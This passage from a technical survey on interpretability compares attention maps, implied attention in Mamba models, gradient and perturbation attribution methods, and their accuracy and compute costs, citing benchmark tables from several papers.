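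Implied weights differ from softmax weights in ways that matter for a heat map. They can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares. A token's weight also depends on every token between it and the output, since each can shrink the state. There are also far more weight matrices, because every channel has its own. In Ali and colleagues' comparison, a small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a similar transformer has three heads.

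Ali and colleagues drew the implied matrices using absolute values rescaled to a common range, which hides the sign and size of the weights. They mention that some columns that stand out in the pictures had little activity in practice.

Their formula also covers only the core of a Mamba layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes neighboring positions and the SiLU function transforms the result. After the recurrence, a gate rescales the output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes these steps by writing each as a matrix and multiplying the matrices together. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so the paper treats the sigmoid as a coefficient. Like RETAIN's contribution formula, the result treats some coefficients as fixed even though the input determines them. The paper also derives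 similar matrices for Mamba-2 and two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin.

Both papers tested their maps on ImageNet by blacking out pixels and averaging the classifier's accuracy over removals of 10% to 90%. Accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. In the "attribution" rows, the Mamba maps multiply implied weights by gradients, while the transformer's maps multiply relevance scores by gradients, as in Chefer and colleagues' method.

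| Average accuracy (%) | Mamba, core only | Mamba, whole layer | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first, averaged weights (lower is better) | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Highest-ranked first, rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Highest-ranked first, attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest-ranked first, averaged weights (higher is better) | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Lowest-ranked first, rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
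| Lowest-ranked first, attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

Including the whole layer improved every score, which is good evidence that the core matrix left out something important. The convolution seems to matter most. When Wolf and colleagues used their maps to separate objects from the background, they classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 75.1% without the gate and 70.0% without the convolution. That test measures plausibility, so the accuracy scores are better evidence of faithfulness.

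Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, calculated the whole vector that each token adds to a Mamba layer's output and used its length as the token's importance, as norm-based analysis does for transformers. The SiLU function prevents an exact split between tokens because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso applied SiLU to each token's part separately and accepted the resulting error.

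They compared the maps with word alignments in translation, which again tests plausibility, using the best layer for each method. Error rates were 0.69 to 0.85 for Ali and colleagues' implied attention and 0.35 to 0.52 for the vector lengths, depending on the model and dataset. In a more controlled test, small Mamba-2 models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the source of each copied token was known. Average precision, which is 1 when all the correct connections rank first, was 0.49 for implied attention and 0.86 for vector lengths.

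Removing SiLU from the model makes the division into tokens exact, but requires further training. After that training, a model with 370 million parameters scored 83.3 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, slightly below the 83.6 scored by a model that had the same amount of training and kept SiLU. Their alignment errors were equal, so the exact division gave no better alignments than the approximation.

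Hybrid models complicate this further. Jamba and Hymba combine Mamba layers with ordinary attention, and Griffin combines another kind of recurrence with attention over nearby tokens. Pitorro and Treviso note that hybrids often outperform models made of one kind of layer. If one layer in eight uses attention, a heat map of its weights leaves out the other seven, which can also move information between positions. Rollout across the whole model would have to multiply softmax weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one, by the recurrent layers' implied weights, which can be negative and of any size. Pitorro and Treviso think hybrids may need adapted methods.

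### What simpler encoders cost in accuracy

A developer can instead choose an architecture that makes the weights easier to interpret, but the model will be less accurate. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients did when the models had no encoder. The table compares the accuracy of that paper's models, measured as the percentage of test examples each classified correctly.

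| Dataset and attention | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers, hierarchical | 74.6 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Yahoo Answers, single layer | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB, hierarchical | 50.3 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| IMDB, single layer | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon, hierarchical | 56.9 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Amazon, single layer | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp, hierarchical | 63.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 |
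| Yelp, single layer | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

Removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The largest drop, on Amazon reviews, amounts to about 41,600 more mistakes on a test set of 650,000. Serrano and Smith think an encoder matters more there because the dataset has many documents for each distinct word. Without an encoder, the word embeddings alone must store everything the classifier learns.

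The convolutional encoder, which mixes only nearby words, lost 0.9 to 2.4 points, so it may be a reasonable compromise for reviews. The network without an encoder was about 20 points less accurate than BERT, a transformer, in Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment task.

The loss in performance also depends on the task. Jain and Wallace found that convolutional and averaging encoders performed about as well as recurrent ones on classification, but "markedly worse" on question answering. Question answering can require the network to connect words in different positions. Given the text "John travelled to the kitchen. Sandra travelled to the garden.", for example, it has to connect "Sandra" with "garden" to answer "Where is Sandra?" When each vector depends on one word alone, the vector for "garden" would be identical if John and Sandra had swapped places, so attending to it can't reveal who went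 there.

RETAIN showed that an interpretable model need not lose accuracy, but such a model has to be trained from scratch. Convolutional networks may similarly need new final layers for class activation mapping, or a separately trained module to draw their maps.

### Comparing maps from different architectures

Suppose a hospital replaces a recurrent classifier with a transformer, and the heat maps highlight different words. The new model may rely on different evidence, or the difference may come from the method, since the old map probably showed one layer's weights and the new one combines 144 heads through rollout. The models may also divide the text into different tokens and mix context to different degrees. If the hospital later moves to a state-space model, it will need another method. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which covers convolutional, transformer and Mamba models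 for images, notes that Mamba, a state-space model, requires its own rules for relevance propagation.

Test scores aren't enough to decide such comparisons, because they depend on the model as well as the map. In the ImageNet table, the core-only Mamba weights beat the transformer's averaged weights when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and lost when the lowest-ranked were removed first. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy in both tests. They warn that such scores can be used to compare explanation methods for one model, but not to establish that one model is more explainable than another.

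Sarpong and Commey list a property called implementation invariance, which requires two models to receive the same explanation if they give the same output for every input. Methods that use only inputs and outputs have this property when run with the same settings and random samples. Attention weights lack it, since two networks can compute the same function with different attention weights. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know which words affect decisions, but it may be an advantage for someone studying how a particular network works, because a method with this property can't show any difference between two networks that reach the same answers in different ways.

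Using one model-agnostic method for all models removes part of the problem. *Less is More* (2025) tested such a method on a convolutional network, vision transformers and two Mamba-based image classifiers, and reported good results on all of them. But whatever replaces the removed pixels can still favor one architecture, as it did with T-TAME.

### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation when other methods exist for that purpose. They observed that researchers in the dispute mostly want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out address this question directly. These methods usually take into account the whole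 path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point on that path.

They also found it ironic that researchers often judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer might as well use gradients if they are good enough to be the standard.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish how sensitive a model is to an input from how much that input contributed. If a score is 3x and x is 0, the gradient is 3, so the model is sensitive to x, but x contributes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0, the correct contribution. They recommend no single method, so the developer faces a difficult choice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

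Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients are still very efficient, even though the model computes attention weights anyway, because they take one line of code and one backward pass. Fast attention code strengthens this argument because it supports gradients but doesn't keep the weights. A backward pass needs memory for the vectors in each layer, but this memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square.

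Another reply is that training can improve attention, which is the aim of the diversity LSTM and tying. This defense is weaker because it requires a new model and because experiments with those methods showed that they don't guarantee that a weight identifies a word. Translation, where attention matters most to performance, isn't a clear exception either. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Ding and colleagues (2019) in which input attribution gave better word alignments than attention did.

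They accept that attention may be useful for other goals. In a study by Strout and colleagues (2019), for example, attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. They also consider the role of attention heads a legitimate subject of research. Their argument is convincing against heat maps of weights alone, but less so against methods that combine the weights with other information, such as attention multiplied by gradients.

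### What model-agnostic methods cost

The methods that work on any model also have costs, starting with the number of times they run it.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Readable attention layers | 1 |
| Gradient | Differentiable model, access to internals | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Differentiable model, access to internals | 1 and a backward pass for each step on the path |
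| Leave-one-out | Output scores | 180 for a 179-word review |
| LIME | Output scores | 5,000 by default for text |
| Kernel SHAP | Output scores | 500 in Yoshikawa and colleagues' experiments |
| RISE | Output scores | 4,000 to 8,000 in the T-TAME experiments |

Exact Shapley values would require testing every subset of the inputs, which takes 1,048,576 runs for 20 words, so Kernel SHAP tests only a sample. Several thousand runs are practical for a small classifier, since a computer can process many altered copies at once, but much less practical for a large language model with a long prompt. Newer methods may need fewer runs. In the *Less is More* experiments, an existing method called HSIC-Attribution used 500 runs for a convolutional network.

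Altered inputs can also be unlike anything the model was trained on. Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may then drop because the input is unusual rather than because an important word is missing. Attention weights and plain gradients avoid this problem because they use only the original input.

Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to represent a missing feature, and both have problems. Suppose a hospital model receives the patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Replacing each missing feature with a value from another patient can produce a pregnant man. Averaging over real patients who share the remaining features avoids impossible cases, but those averages are hard to estimate when there are many features. They can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the model uses only pregnancy, learning that a patient is male still changes its expected prediction,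 so sex receives some of the credit.

These methods can also be made to mislead, as Pruthi and colleagues did with attention. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have manipulated attribution maps almost at will with negligible changes to the predictions. For instance, a classifier that relies on gender could learn to recognize LIME's altered texts by their placeholders and ignore gender in them. LIME would then assign gender little importance, although it still determines decisions on real applications.
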